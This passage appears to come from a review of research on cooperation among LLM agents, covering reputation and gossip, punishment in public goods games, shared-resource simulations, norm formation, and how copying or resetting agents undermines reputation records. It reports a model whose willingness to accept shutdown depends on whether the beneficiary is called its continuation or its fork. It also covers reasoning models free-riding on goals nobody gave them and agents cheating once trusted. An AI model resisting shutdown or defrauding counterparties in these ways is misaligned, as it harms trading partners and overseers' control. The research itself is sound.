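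These results look much better than CoopEval's for reputation, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. A gift in the gossip study produced five times what the giver gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. CoopEval also mixed different models in one population, so an agent's partners might interpret a record quite differently than it did.

### Which judging rule does a model use?

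Whether gossip or a record can support cooperation depends on how agents judge what they read. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires and colleagues asked 21 LLMs to judge people who had helped or refused to help someone else, using many examples set in different social contexts. The models only judged, so they had no points to maximise.

A model's judging rule consists of four numbers: how often it approves of helping a good person, refusing a good one, helping a bad one and refusing a bad one. Unlike the fixed rules that theorists study, such as image scoring, a model's rule can be inconsistent, so it might approve of refusing a bad person in six examples out of ten.

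Pires and colleagues then put the extracted rules into an evolutionary model to see how much people would cooperate if everyone relied on the LLM's judgements. A simplified version with two judges shows why the rule matters. Both judges approve of 95 per cent of help to good people, 5 per cent of refusals to help good people and 90 per cent of help to bad people. They differ only on refusals to help bad people, where the tolerant judge approves of 90 per cent and the strict judge approves of 10 per cent.

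In a population of discriminators, who help good people and refuse bad ones, let g be the share in good standing and x the judge's approval rate for refusing bad people. The share settles where

g = 0.95g + x(1 − g), so g = x/(0.05 + x)

The tolerant judge leaves 95 per cent of the population in good standing. The strict one leaves only 67 per cent, because people keep losing their good standing for refusing to cooperate with those who have already lost theirs.

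Under the strict judge, discriminators also earn less than someone who helps everybody. If b = 3, c = 1 and each person gives and receives once per round, discriminators earn 2g, or about 1.33. A newcomer who helps everybody almost always looks good to this judge and earns about 1.80. Such helpers will multiply until too few discriminators remain to keep defectors out. Under the tolerant judge, discriminators earn 1.89 and the indiscriminate helper earns 1.84, so discriminators keep a small advantage.

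The LLMs agreed closely on how to judge behaviour towards people with good reputations. They differed on how to judge people who cooperated with someone of bad reputation, and a single LLM's judgements of these cases could also vary. In the evolutionary model, such differences substantially changed how much people cooperated. The researchers could shift the LLMs' judgements by changing the prompt, and stating a goal for the LLM to serve when judging had the largest effect.

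The study is about people who take an LLM's advice, and it doesn't establish that an LLM agent would follow its own verdicts when its points were at stake. The study matters most to an owner who uses a model to grade disputes. If the furniture maker's agent turns away a haulier with a bad record, one grader might call this prudent and another might call it a broken deal, and traders would learn to behave differently under each. The owner could find out how a grader tends to rule before using it, by giving it invented disputes of all four kinds and counting its verdicts.

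### Incentive or familiar story

The *same effect* claim therefore holds better for some mechanisms than for others. Repetition raises cooperation among recent models, at least in two-player games with simple choices. Contracts and mediators raise it more widely, though GPT-4o gained much less from them than newer models did. Reputation works well for several models when agents exchange judgements in words, but poorly when agents in a mixed population have only histories to judge by.

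We don't yet know how many of these successes come from incentives. Models are trained on many stories in which people with good reputations prosper and gossip exposes cheats, so a model could cooperate because the prompt resembles one of those stories.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison of known and unknown endings is the best evidence against this explanation. The version with a known ending keeps the gossip and most of the accompanying story but removes the future benefit of a good reputation. DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini almost always gave when the ending was unknown and almost never when it was known, as an agent that follows incentives should. GPT-4o mini hardly changed, so it may well have been following the story.

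Even the models that changed could have reproduced a textbook answer instead of weighing the payoffs. Game theory courses teach this contrast between games with known and unknown endings, and the prompt specified which kind the agents were playing. The prompt could also include a reminder of how to reason about each kind, although removing the reminder mainly affected weaker models.

A stricter test of the incentive explanation keeps the prompt's wording fixed and changes only how much the next round counts. In the donation game, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the next round counts for at least c/b, or one fifth, as much as the present one. Zhu and colleagues found that models generally gave more as this weight increased, and that reasoning models responded most. This supports the incentive explanation, but a jump in giving near one fifth would support it more strongly, because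 a vague association between the future and being nice would produce a gradual rise.

CoopEval's reputation results suggest the opposite, since its agents cooperated less when future interaction would last longer. So does a follow-up that Tewolde describes, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which told agents how similar their decisions tended to be to their partner's. If two agents decide alike, each has a reason to cooperate, because the other will probably do the same. Cooperation rose with the reported similarity, but it made little difference whether the score came from relevant tests or random controls. The agents seem to have responded to being called similar, largely regardless of whether the score was informative.

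Contracts might raise cooperation because they change the payoffs or because they resemble the many promises in a model's training text, and nobody has yet separated these two explanations. The earlier test for fines would work here too. The owner of the freight marketplace could offer two contracts with the same wording, but set the compensation for a breach below the gain from reselling in one and above it in the other. An agent that keeps its promises equally under both may be honouring the agreement itself. The owner would then need to check whether it still does so after the haulier rewrites its prompt.

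## Do punishment and shared norms work among LLM agents?

Under a contract, the marketplace collects the penalty for a breach. If traders have to punish one another instead, one of them must be willing to pay to do so. Suppose the freight marketplace lets any trader spend £1 to take £3 from a haulier that broke a deal. The furniture maker's agent has lost its lorry space, and spending £1 won't bring it back. A human trader might pay anyway because she is angry, as the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment seem to have done when they punished free riders they would never meet again.

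An LLM agent could have its own reasons to pay for punishment. The haulier may treat it better next time, it may be prompted to punish cheats, or its model may have learned from human writing that cheats get punished. In *Outraged AI*, agents punished unfair strangers more often than people did. But those agents were onlookers, and punishment within a group also has to target the free riders and change what they do.

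### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game adapted from a 2006 human experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and each round went like this:

1. Each agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or a group that didn't.
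2. Each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within each group.
3. Members of the sanctioning group saw one another's contributions and could spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. A token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took away 3.

The agents couldn't talk, and the program reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could build a relationship with a particular partner. The prompt gave them no goal, but it told them to reason deeply about the best strategy when they chose a group.

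Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes. When all seven are in the sanctioning group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains 20 − (1.6 × 20)/7, or about 15.4, compared with contributing them. The other six can cancel that gain by spending a total of six tokens on punishment.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
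|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | near 0% in the final rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
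| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The models' contributions followed four patterns over time. The four models without built-in reasoning came to contribute a lot and kept doing so. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions fell to zero, while o3-mini on its low and medium settings stayed near a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens. Contributions from o1-preview and from o3-mini on its high setting swung up and down, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

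Llama contributed as much as people did and chose sanctions nearly every time, but it gave about 17 rewards for each punishment, while people punished more often than they rewarded. Rewards are easier to explain than punishments because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so two agents that reward each other lose nothing. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

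The payoffs show that the agents did punish, though. Llama agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, which would have earned them about 51.2 tokens a round without punishment. They earned 46.8, so each must have spent about one token a round on punishment. On its high setting, o3-mini would have earned about 47.5 without punishment but earned only 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. These agents were willing to pay for punishment, but it did their group more harm than good.

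It is harder to tell whether sanctions raised contributions, because the agents chose their own groups. A model inclined to contribute may also have been inclined to choose sanctions. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to assign the same model to groups with and without sanctions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* made this kind of comparison with smaller models and found that the option to punish slightly lowered contributions.

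### Why reasoning models free-rode

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into categories. Agents in the cooperative pattern were 63 percentage points more likely than those in the declining pattern to mention encouraging cooperation. Agents in the declining pattern more often mentioned the Nash equilibrium (by 32 points), benefiting from others' contributions (28 points) and keeping things simple (27 points). One of o1-mini's written reasons was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise the agent's own payoff.

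o1-mini pursued its own payoff, although nobody had told it to. This fits the suggestion that reasoning can lead a model to adopt a goal that its prompt doesn't give it, as seemed to happen in Li and Shirado's experiment. But o1-mini did badly, earning about 40 tokens a round when agents that sustain full cooperation can earn up to 52. It joined the group without sanctions 72 per cent of the time. Its reasoning identified the best move within a group but did not account for how much more it could earn in a better group.

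The amount of reasoning alone doesn't explain the results. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the low reasoning setting to 12.6 on the high one. On the medium setting, it always chose sanctions and never contributed 5 tokens or less. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected when the researchers varied the game's parameters and when they presented the game as a story. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the o1 models' free-riding is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

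### Agents that punish because their prompts say so

A designer could avoid the question of motive by instructing some agents to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did this with the diner's dilemma, in which friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally and each is then tempted to order something expensive. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four. Their prompts assigned them strategies from a 1992 mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

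| Strategy | What it orders | Whom it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cooperator | The budget meal | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | The budget meal | Anyone who orders the premium meal |
| Moralist | The budget meal | Anyone who orders the premium meal, and anyone who fails to punish |
| Reluctant cooperator | The premium meal until someone punishes it, then the budget meal | Nobody |

Everyone would rather leave the punishing to others. Moralists address this problem by also punishing agents that don't punish.

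After each meal, every agent compared its score with a randomly chosen agent's and sometimes adopted that agent's strategy. The chance of switching was 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the other agent's score minus its own. An agent had a 50 per cent chance of switching if the scores were equal and an 88 per cent chance if the other agent was two points ahead.

The researchers ran three simulations for each of two starting mixes of strategies. Punishment took away three times what the punisher gave up in one simulation and six times what the punisher gave up in another. In the third, the researchers gave no figures and let the model decide. With either stated penalty, moralists and cooperator-punishers replaced the reluctant cooperators within ten meals. When no penalty was stated, the reluctant cooperators took over in both mixes, probably because the model chose penalties that were too small.

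Warnakulasuriya and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The results are also limited evidence about LLM agents, because the prompts said who would punish and how reluctant cooperators would respond, and the formula decided how strategies spread. The model followed its assigned strategy reliably, every time when ordering meals and almost every time when punishing. A marketplace owner could therefore give an agent the job of punishing, but should set the size of the penalty instead of leaving it to the agents.

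The owner would also have to be careful about which rule the agents enforced. Boyd and Richerson called their paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* because moralists can make almost any behaviour advantageous. If hauliers' agents punished any haulier that cut its prices, the same mechanism would sustain a cartel.

### How early agents managed a shared resource

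Punishment requires agreement on what counts as a violation. In a fishery, the rule could be a limit on each boat's catch, but a limit helps only if it is low enough for the fish to recover. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents often failed to agree on a limit that low.

Five agents fished a lake like the one in the earlier example, where the remaining fish doubled each month. In two other scenarios with the same mathematics, they shared a pasture or a river. Each month, the agents privately chose how much to take, saw what everyone had taken and then talked. A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs, while most models never succeeded.

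Poor calculation seems to have caused many of these failures. When asked to choose a catch on their own, even the best models chose a sustainable one no more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer. The more successful models overused the resource about 22 per cent more when they couldn't talk.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource lasted about four months longer on average. They call this universalisation, a form of moral reasoning based on considering what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them couldn't work out. Giving them the number without mentioning everyone else would show how much the moral reasoning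 added.

They also tested whether an established norm could survive a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and catches became much less equal. The original agents couldn't fine the newcomer, so they could only argue with it. In one run, they persuaded it to take less after a large first catch.

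### Voting on a norm when the payoffs are hidden

GovSim gave its agents the rate at which the fish would regrow. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), ten agents fished a lake, each choosing an effort between 0 and 1. They could see one another's effort and total payoff, but the researchers did not tell them how effort determined the catch or how quickly the stock recovered, partly because a model given the payoff rules may just recall a solution from its training text.

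Every villager had to eat a fixed amount of fish each round, and one whose payoff fell below zero died. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first villager starved, so agents could fail by fishing too little as well as too much. Each round, after fishing, an agent could:

- punish one other villager for violating the community's standards
- revise its own strategy after seeing how others had done
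- propose a community policy in words, then vote on everyone's proposals

All agents read the winning policy before they fished again.

The researchers first ran the simulation with simple programs that copied the strategies of richer neighbours according to a formula. The LLM agents only read about their neighbours' results and drew their own conclusions, so "imitation" means something weaker for them.

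The researchers varied how quickly the fish regrew. The lake could hold 300 fish, and regrowth was fastest when it was half full. At that level, the ten villagers could together take up to 15 fish a round indefinitely in the scarce setting (growth rate r = 0.2) and 45 in the rich one (r = 0.6). The researchers also gave each agent an altruistic starting strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others did. They ran seven models for up to 50 rounds, ten times in each condition.

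| | Scarce fish | Plentiful fish |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic start | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer than with a selfish start; smaller models still collapsed early | Smaller models sometimes fished too little and starved |
| Selfish start | Most populations overfished and collapsed early | Smaller models often lasted longer than with an altruistic start; DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit |

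An altruistic norm therefore did not always help. Restraint protected a lake that recovered slowly, but could starve the villagers when fish were plentiful. With plentiful fish, the choice of model explained 28 per cent of the variation in survival, and the starting strategies only 2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting strategies, while DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model. With scarce fish, differences between models were much smaller, and only one pair of models differed reliably.

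The proposed policies help explain DeepSeek-R1's success. In one example, its agents first recommended full effort, cut this to 0.6 by round 10, and later allowed a range of 0.6 to 0.65. By round 50, they proposed support for the poorest villagers and penalties for exceeding the range. GPT-4o's agents didn't reach 0.6 until round 30 and then kept repeating the same advice.

Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Populations with neither voting nor information about their neighbours' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only the information lasted 17.6, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. The average across all four versions was 21.0 rounds, which implies that the full version, with both, lasted about 23. Adding information about successful neighbours to a vote therefore seems to have shortened survival. When a lake is overfished,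 the richest villager is often the one that has taken the most fish, and agents that copy it will deplete the stock.

Voting helped some models more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds and the other two models averaged 32.3. The prompt also included an instruction to base effort on both the community policy and the agent's own strategy, so agents followed the norm at least partly because of that instruction.

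The experiment provides little evidence about punishment. The stock ran down faster when the researchers switched punishment off partway through, but they did this only with the simple programs. The listed settings also put the cost of punishing at zero. If the LLM runs used the same setting, the agents never had to punish at their own expense, which anger helps people do.

### A generous example and what it leaves behind

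Agents can also learn a norm by watching others follow it. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added "anchoring agents", programs that always contributed everything, to groups of ten in a public goods game. Everyone started with 10 tokens and could contribute any share of what they had. The game tripled the pot and divided it equally, so a contributor got back 0.3 tokens for each token contributed. The game lasted ten rounds, and wealth carried over from one round to the next.

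The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in groups with zero, one or two anchors. They also varied whether agents saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether they knew when the game would end. In the baseline condition without anchors, the share that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. With one anchor, the other agents' contributions almost stopped falling, and with two they rose slightly. Showing individual contributions helped about as much as adding one anchor.

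Before each decision, agents predicted what the others would give. This let the researchers split each contribution into what the others actually gave, the error in the agent's prediction, and the gap between its prediction and its own contribution. Compared with agents in groups without anchors, agents with two anchors underestimated the others by 5 points more and gave 4 points less relative to their predictions. If the others give 60 per cent, shifts of that size would turn an agent that predicts and gives 60 into one that predicts 55 and gives 51.

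Hu and colleagues call this strategic free-riding, and argue that the anchors raised contributions by improving the surroundings while the agents' own preferences got worse. But an agent that gives 51 per cent when the rest give 60 behaves much like most of Fischbacher and colleagues' conditional cooperators, who also gave slightly less than the others.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the norm lasted by placing each agent in a single final round with nine new strangers and no anchors. Each agent lost its record of the game and kept only the last summary of its beliefs. They report that most agents returned to self-interest. Having played with anchors made no significant difference overall, but the model used made a large one. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, GPT-4.1 gave very little, and Gemini remained highly generous.

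GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more if it had previously played with two anchors and visible contributions. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a strategic mask that persisted from the earlier game, not to moral learning. But if they interpret stopping cooperation as reverting and continuing it as wearing a mask, it is hard to see what behavior would have counted as holding the norm.

### Does the test separate following a norm from holding it?

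A person holds a norm, in the sense that matters here, if she still places some value on keeping it when her companions change and nobody is watching. The final round tests for this, but the agent also loses its partners, most of its memory, the generous examples and any prospect of another round at the same time.

An agent that had come to value the rule "give what the others give" could still fail the test, because that rule doesn't require generosity among nine strangers whose behaviour the agent can't see. The lost memory is an even bigger problem. The models' parameters didn't change during the game, so a norm could reach the final round only through the text the agent kept. If the agent's summary described what the other players usually did but not what one ought to do, the researchers had removed the norm themselves.

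Passing the test wouldn't prove much either. Gemini was generous to strangers whether or not it had met an anchor, so its generosity probably came from its training. An agent whose summary said that people usually contribute might also give more only because it expected the strangers to contribute more.

Hu and colleagues didn't give the test to people, but Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand ran a similar one on people in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which another round was either likely or unlikely, then played one-off games with strangers. Those for whom another round had been likely, which made cooperation worthwhile, were more generous in the one-off games. People can therefore carry some cooperation into a new setting, although these participants still remembered the earlier games. Many people would fail a stricter standard,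 since most of Fehr and Gächter's students ended up contributing nothing to strangers when there was no punishment.

A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could give an agent new partners but let it keep its full history, or remove the anchors and leave the rest of the group in place. They could then raise the cost of contributing until the agent stopped. The cost at which it stopped would give an estimate of its delta parameter. If agents from groups with anchors kept contributing at higher costs than agents from other groups, even when their choices were private and there were no later rounds, the norm would have acquired some value for them.

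### The part that carries over

The willingness to sanction is the part of the human pattern that carries over most clearly, though in a different form. Several models paid to punish without being told to, but most of them preferred rewards. Llama 3 punished reliably when its prompt assigned it the role of punisher. Anger makes some people pay for punishment that benefits their whole group. An instruction can replace anger in agents, but somebody has to write it. The haulage firm and the furniture maker would each prefer other firms' agents to do the punishing, so the problem of who pays moves from the agents to their owners.

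Sanctions from other agents plausibly affect how LLM agents behave, but this remains unproven. The market experiment in *Institutional AI* is better evidence that sanctions can work, but its penalties came from the system instead of from other firms' agents. Lasting attachment to norms has the least support. Voting and generous examples changed what agents did while they could see the policy or example, but nobody has yet shown that agents come to value a norm for its own sake.

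Therefore, if the marketplace's traders agree on a norm about promised space, the owner shouldn't expect their agents to learn it over months of trading. The owner can show the norm to both agents at the start of every deal and collect the penalties itself.

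## What changes when an agent can be copied, reset or altered?

The freight marketplace has to know whom to charge before it can collect a penalty. This is usually simple with human traders, because someone who broke a deal last month still has the same body, memory and bank account. But a haulier that uses an AI agent can replace the model and keep the account, wipe the agent's memory of a dispute, or run fifty copies under fifty names.

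### What "the same agent" could mean

An LLM agent consists of a model's weights, a prompt, a memory, and the tools and code around them. It trades through an account that somebody owns. The marketplace could attach a record to any of these, but each choice has a drawback.

| The record follows the | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Weights | Rival hauliers may use the same model, so one firm's broken deals would count against the others |
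| Prompt | The haulier can reword it every day |
| Memory | The haulier can delete, edit or copy it |
| Account | The record may describe a model that the haulier has since replaced |
| Owner | One record covers all the firm's agents, good and bad |

A reputation record meant to predict an agent's behavior should follow the weights, prompt and memory that produce its choices. A record meant to deter cheating should follow whoever is harmed by a bad record. For a human trader, both records would follow the same person, so designers of human reputation systems rarely have to choose between them.

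Asking the models doesn't help much, because their answers can change with the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted shutdown to benefit an instance called its continuation but almost never to benefit one called its fork, even though the prompts described both as having the same weights and context.

### The case against reputation for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation is the wrong tool for governing LLM agents. They describe reputation as a loop in which a trader's conduct produces a record, the record determines who gets the next order, and losing orders corrects the trader's conduct. This works only if the trader stays much the same, cares about losing its good name and can't easily get a new one. They argue that LLM agents meet none of these conditions.

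Continuity matters because a record is useful only if past conduct predicts future conduct. The haulier can swap the model behind its account overnight, and the model's provider may update it without telling anyone. Models differ enough that a switch from one like Claude 3.5 to one like DeepSeek-R1 would make the haulier's record worthless. But a record can remain useful after some changes, just as a restaurant's old reviews are still worth reading after it changes chefs. The value of an agent's record depends on how often the agent's parts change and how much each change matters, which Hu and colleagues discuss but don't measure.

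They argue that a penalty does not change an agent's weights, because these stay fixed while the agent works. They imagine a "virtual jail", in which somebody writes into an agent's context that it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may respond with remorse, but clearing the context erases the lesson.

The example shows that an agent may learn nothing from being punished. The threat of punishment can still deter it, because an agent can respond to a penalty it has only read about, as DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed to do in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment. A harness can supply a warning about the penalty before every deal, but the haulier controls the harness and can leave the warning out.

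Hu and colleagues argue that the conditions for reputation come from having a body that persists, can suffer and can't easily be duplicated. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments sustained reciprocity without being able to suffer, and each kept a fixed identity throughout a game. This suggests that a lasting identity matters more than the capacity to suffer.

### What a cheap name does to the sums

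The third part of the argument, about identities that are cheap to replace, is the strongest. Take the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a 90 per cent chance of another round (w = 0.9). Suppose that everyone knows everyone's record, and that an agent which once refuses to help a trader in good standing never gets help again. An agent that keeps its good standing earns 2 points a round, so its expected payoff from the next round onwards is

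w(b − c)/(1 − w) = 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18

Refusing once saves 1 point and loses 18, so a calculating agent helps.

Now suppose an agent can give up 0.5 points for a new name, and newcomers start in good standing. If the agent refuses to give, it saves 1 point, uses 0.5 to change its name and can still expect 18 points from later rounds, so it ends up half a point ahead. If it does this every round while the others keep giving, it averages 25 points a game instead of 20. If every agent does it, nobody gives and each loses 0.5 points for every new name.

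The marketplace could respond by requiring an agent with a new name to give once before anyone gives to it. The agent's first round would then bring −1 point instead of 2, a loss of 3. An agent that refuses to give and then renames itself now saves 1 point, loses 0.5 by changing its name and has a 90 per cent chance of losing the 3 points, which leaves it 2.2 points worse off on average than if it had given. This removes the incentive to cheat, but every honest newcomer also loses 3 points. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when names are free, no stable arrangement does better than one that imposes some loss of this kind on newcomers.

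### Records for owners and verified deployments

The marketplace could avoid much of this problem by attaching the record to the haulage firm. The firm has lorries, staff and a legal identity that would be expensive to replace. It loses orders when its agent cheats, and it can rewrite the agent's prompt or choose a better model.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding a person responsible for an agent's conduct works while agents have identifiable operators. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of a long chain may be blamed for conduct she couldn't control. It fails for an agent with no owner, such as one that earns the money to pay for its own computing. They also discuss a proposal from *How to Count AIs* for a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own, so there would always be a responsible owner. The company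 could hold property, sign contracts and go to court.

The concession about operators limits their conclusion considerably. A marketplace can refuse to admit agents without a verified owner, much as banks refuse anonymous customers. Reputation may work well in such a marketplace even if it is unworkable on an open network.

However, an owner's record deters cheating better than it predicts conduct. If the haulier runs fifty agents and moves half of them to an untested model, its past deliveries are a poor guide to its next delivery.

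A record attached to a verified deployment, by contrast, can reflect changes to the agent. Software can produce a cryptographic proof that an account still runs the model, prompt, tools and memory it registered, and the marketplace can reset the record when any of these changes. Hu and colleagues favour this approach, combined with live monitoring and automatic restrictions, but acknowledge that it is unclear how strict the check should be. An agent's memory changes with every deal, so a strict check would keep resetting the record, while a loose one might miss a new one-sentence instruction to put profit first.

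Verification alone doesn't give the haulier much to lose, since it can retire one deployment and register another. The marketplace could therefore use both kinds of record, charging penalties to the firm and showing customers how the firm's current configuration has performed.

### When a good name is worth cashing in

An expensive identity may still not keep an agent honest, because customers trust an agent with a good name with more money. *Tempting the Agent* models this trade-off. An agent's reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. One is its average rating, and the other is the maturity of its record, meaning how much evidence supports the rating. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. In each period, it can do one of two things:

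- serve customers honestly for a fee, and choose how much to spend on quality, which improves later ratings
- take a share of the money that customers have entrusted to it, then carry on with a damaged reputation or start again under a new name

In the paper's main numerical example, the fee is 6 per cent of the business handled, a cheat can take 70 per cent, and a restart costs 0.05, where 1 is the most business an agent can have. Suppose that next period's income counts for 90 per cent as much as this period's. An agent with full business that stays honest for ever earns

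0.06 + 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.9² × 0.06 + … = 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.60

An agent that cheats gains 0.70 at once. The paper gives exact formulas for a simplified case in which reputations hardly change from one period to the next. In that case, restarting lowers the agent's total payoff by slightly less than 0.05, so cheating brings about 0.66 and is the better choice. An agent with a fifth as much business would earn 0.12 by staying honest and about 0.10 by cheating, so honesty is better for it. The two options give equal payoffs at about 45 per cent of full business. Customers would therefore see the agent behave well until enough of them trusted it, and then it would cheat.

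More generally, in this simplified case, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

θ > f/(1 − β)

where θ is the share a cheat can take, f is the fee and β is the weight on next period's income. In the example, 0.7 exceeds 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. If β rises to 0.95, honesty is worth 1.20 at full business, and the agent has no reason to cheat at any level. The paper links β to how often customers arrive, so an agent with frequent customers is safer to trust than one that waits months for its next job.

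A deposit can also make cheating less profitable than honesty. If the agent has to put up 20 per cent of the business it handles and loses this when it cheats, cheating at full business brings about 0.46. Honesty brings 0.54, even if tying up the deposit costs the agent 3 per cent of it each period. In the model, however, honest agents spend no more on quality when deposits rise, and may spend less, because each customer becomes less profitable.

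The paper also compares letting a cheating agent keep its name with a lower rating and forcing it to start again under a new name. A forced restart generally deters cheating more, because an agent that keeps its name also keeps its long record, which still attracts business.

In the donation game, cheats could escape the consequences by taking a new name because other players trusted newcomers fully. The result differs here because customers in this model give a newcomer about 1 per cent of full business. Names that are easy to replace do the most harm where newcomers are trusted straight away.

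The model assumes an agent that calculates perfectly, and the paper has no data on how LLM agents behave. The model may describe the owner better than the agent, since a dishonest haulier could build up an agent's reputation, wait for a large order and then change its prompt.

### Ratings in a live registry

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a registry where new names are cheap and almost anyone can post a rating. The registry launched in January 2026 and uses ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers). By mid-May, the three blockchains in the study held about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. On each blockchain, at most 15 per cent had a valid registration file that listed a service.

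An owner can't rate an agent from the account that owns it, but can easily open another account and do it from there. Reviewers don't have to prove they have dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or task. A score can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

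The researchers traced where each reviewer's account had got its first money, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

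Shared funding doesn't prove manipulation, because a company that opens accounts for many genuine customers could produce the same funding pattern. But in the largest groups, reviewers also worked through long lists of agents with the same scores and labels, which suggests automation.

Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised the average by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether manipulated ratings cost anyone money. The sums involved were often tiny. On Base, the median agent whose payments they could trace had received 70 cents.

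These findings support Hu and colleagues' point that names are easy to acquire, but they don't address whether agents' conduct is continuous or whether sanctions affect them. The suspicious identities belonged to the reviewers, and the registry would have been just as easy to rig if it had listed human sellers. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or task, using medians instead of averages, and limiting the influence of each funder as well as each account. The freight marketplace already avoids much of the problem by logging deliveries and payments itself.

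### Copies that can predict one another

Copying also allows a kind of cooperation that people can rarely use. Suppose two copies of one agent, with the same prompt, play a single round of the donation game and are certain to make the same choice. Either both give and get 2 points each, or both withhold and get nothing. Each therefore expects to do better if it gives, even though they will never meet again and neither has a record.

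Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason for an agent to give. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each copy should withhold and save a point. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should also consider what its choice indicates about what the other copy will do, so it should give.

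Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the second view to agents that are only partly alike. Suppose both players plan to give, and one considers withholding. Let s be the probability that the other would make the same switch. With probability 1 − s the other still gives, so withholding earns (1 − s)b on average. Giving is at least as good when

b − c ≥ (1 − s)b

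and this simplifies to s ≥ c/b. Similarity takes the place that the chance of another round has in direct reciprocity and the chance of knowing a record has in indirect reciprocity. With b = 3 and c = 1, it must be at least one third.

To test whether LLMs follow such reasoning, the researchers gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

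| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never to always, becoming complete at between 60 and 80 per cent similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reached 70 per cent at a similarity of 80 per cent, then fell to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Varied at every level, with a slow rise |

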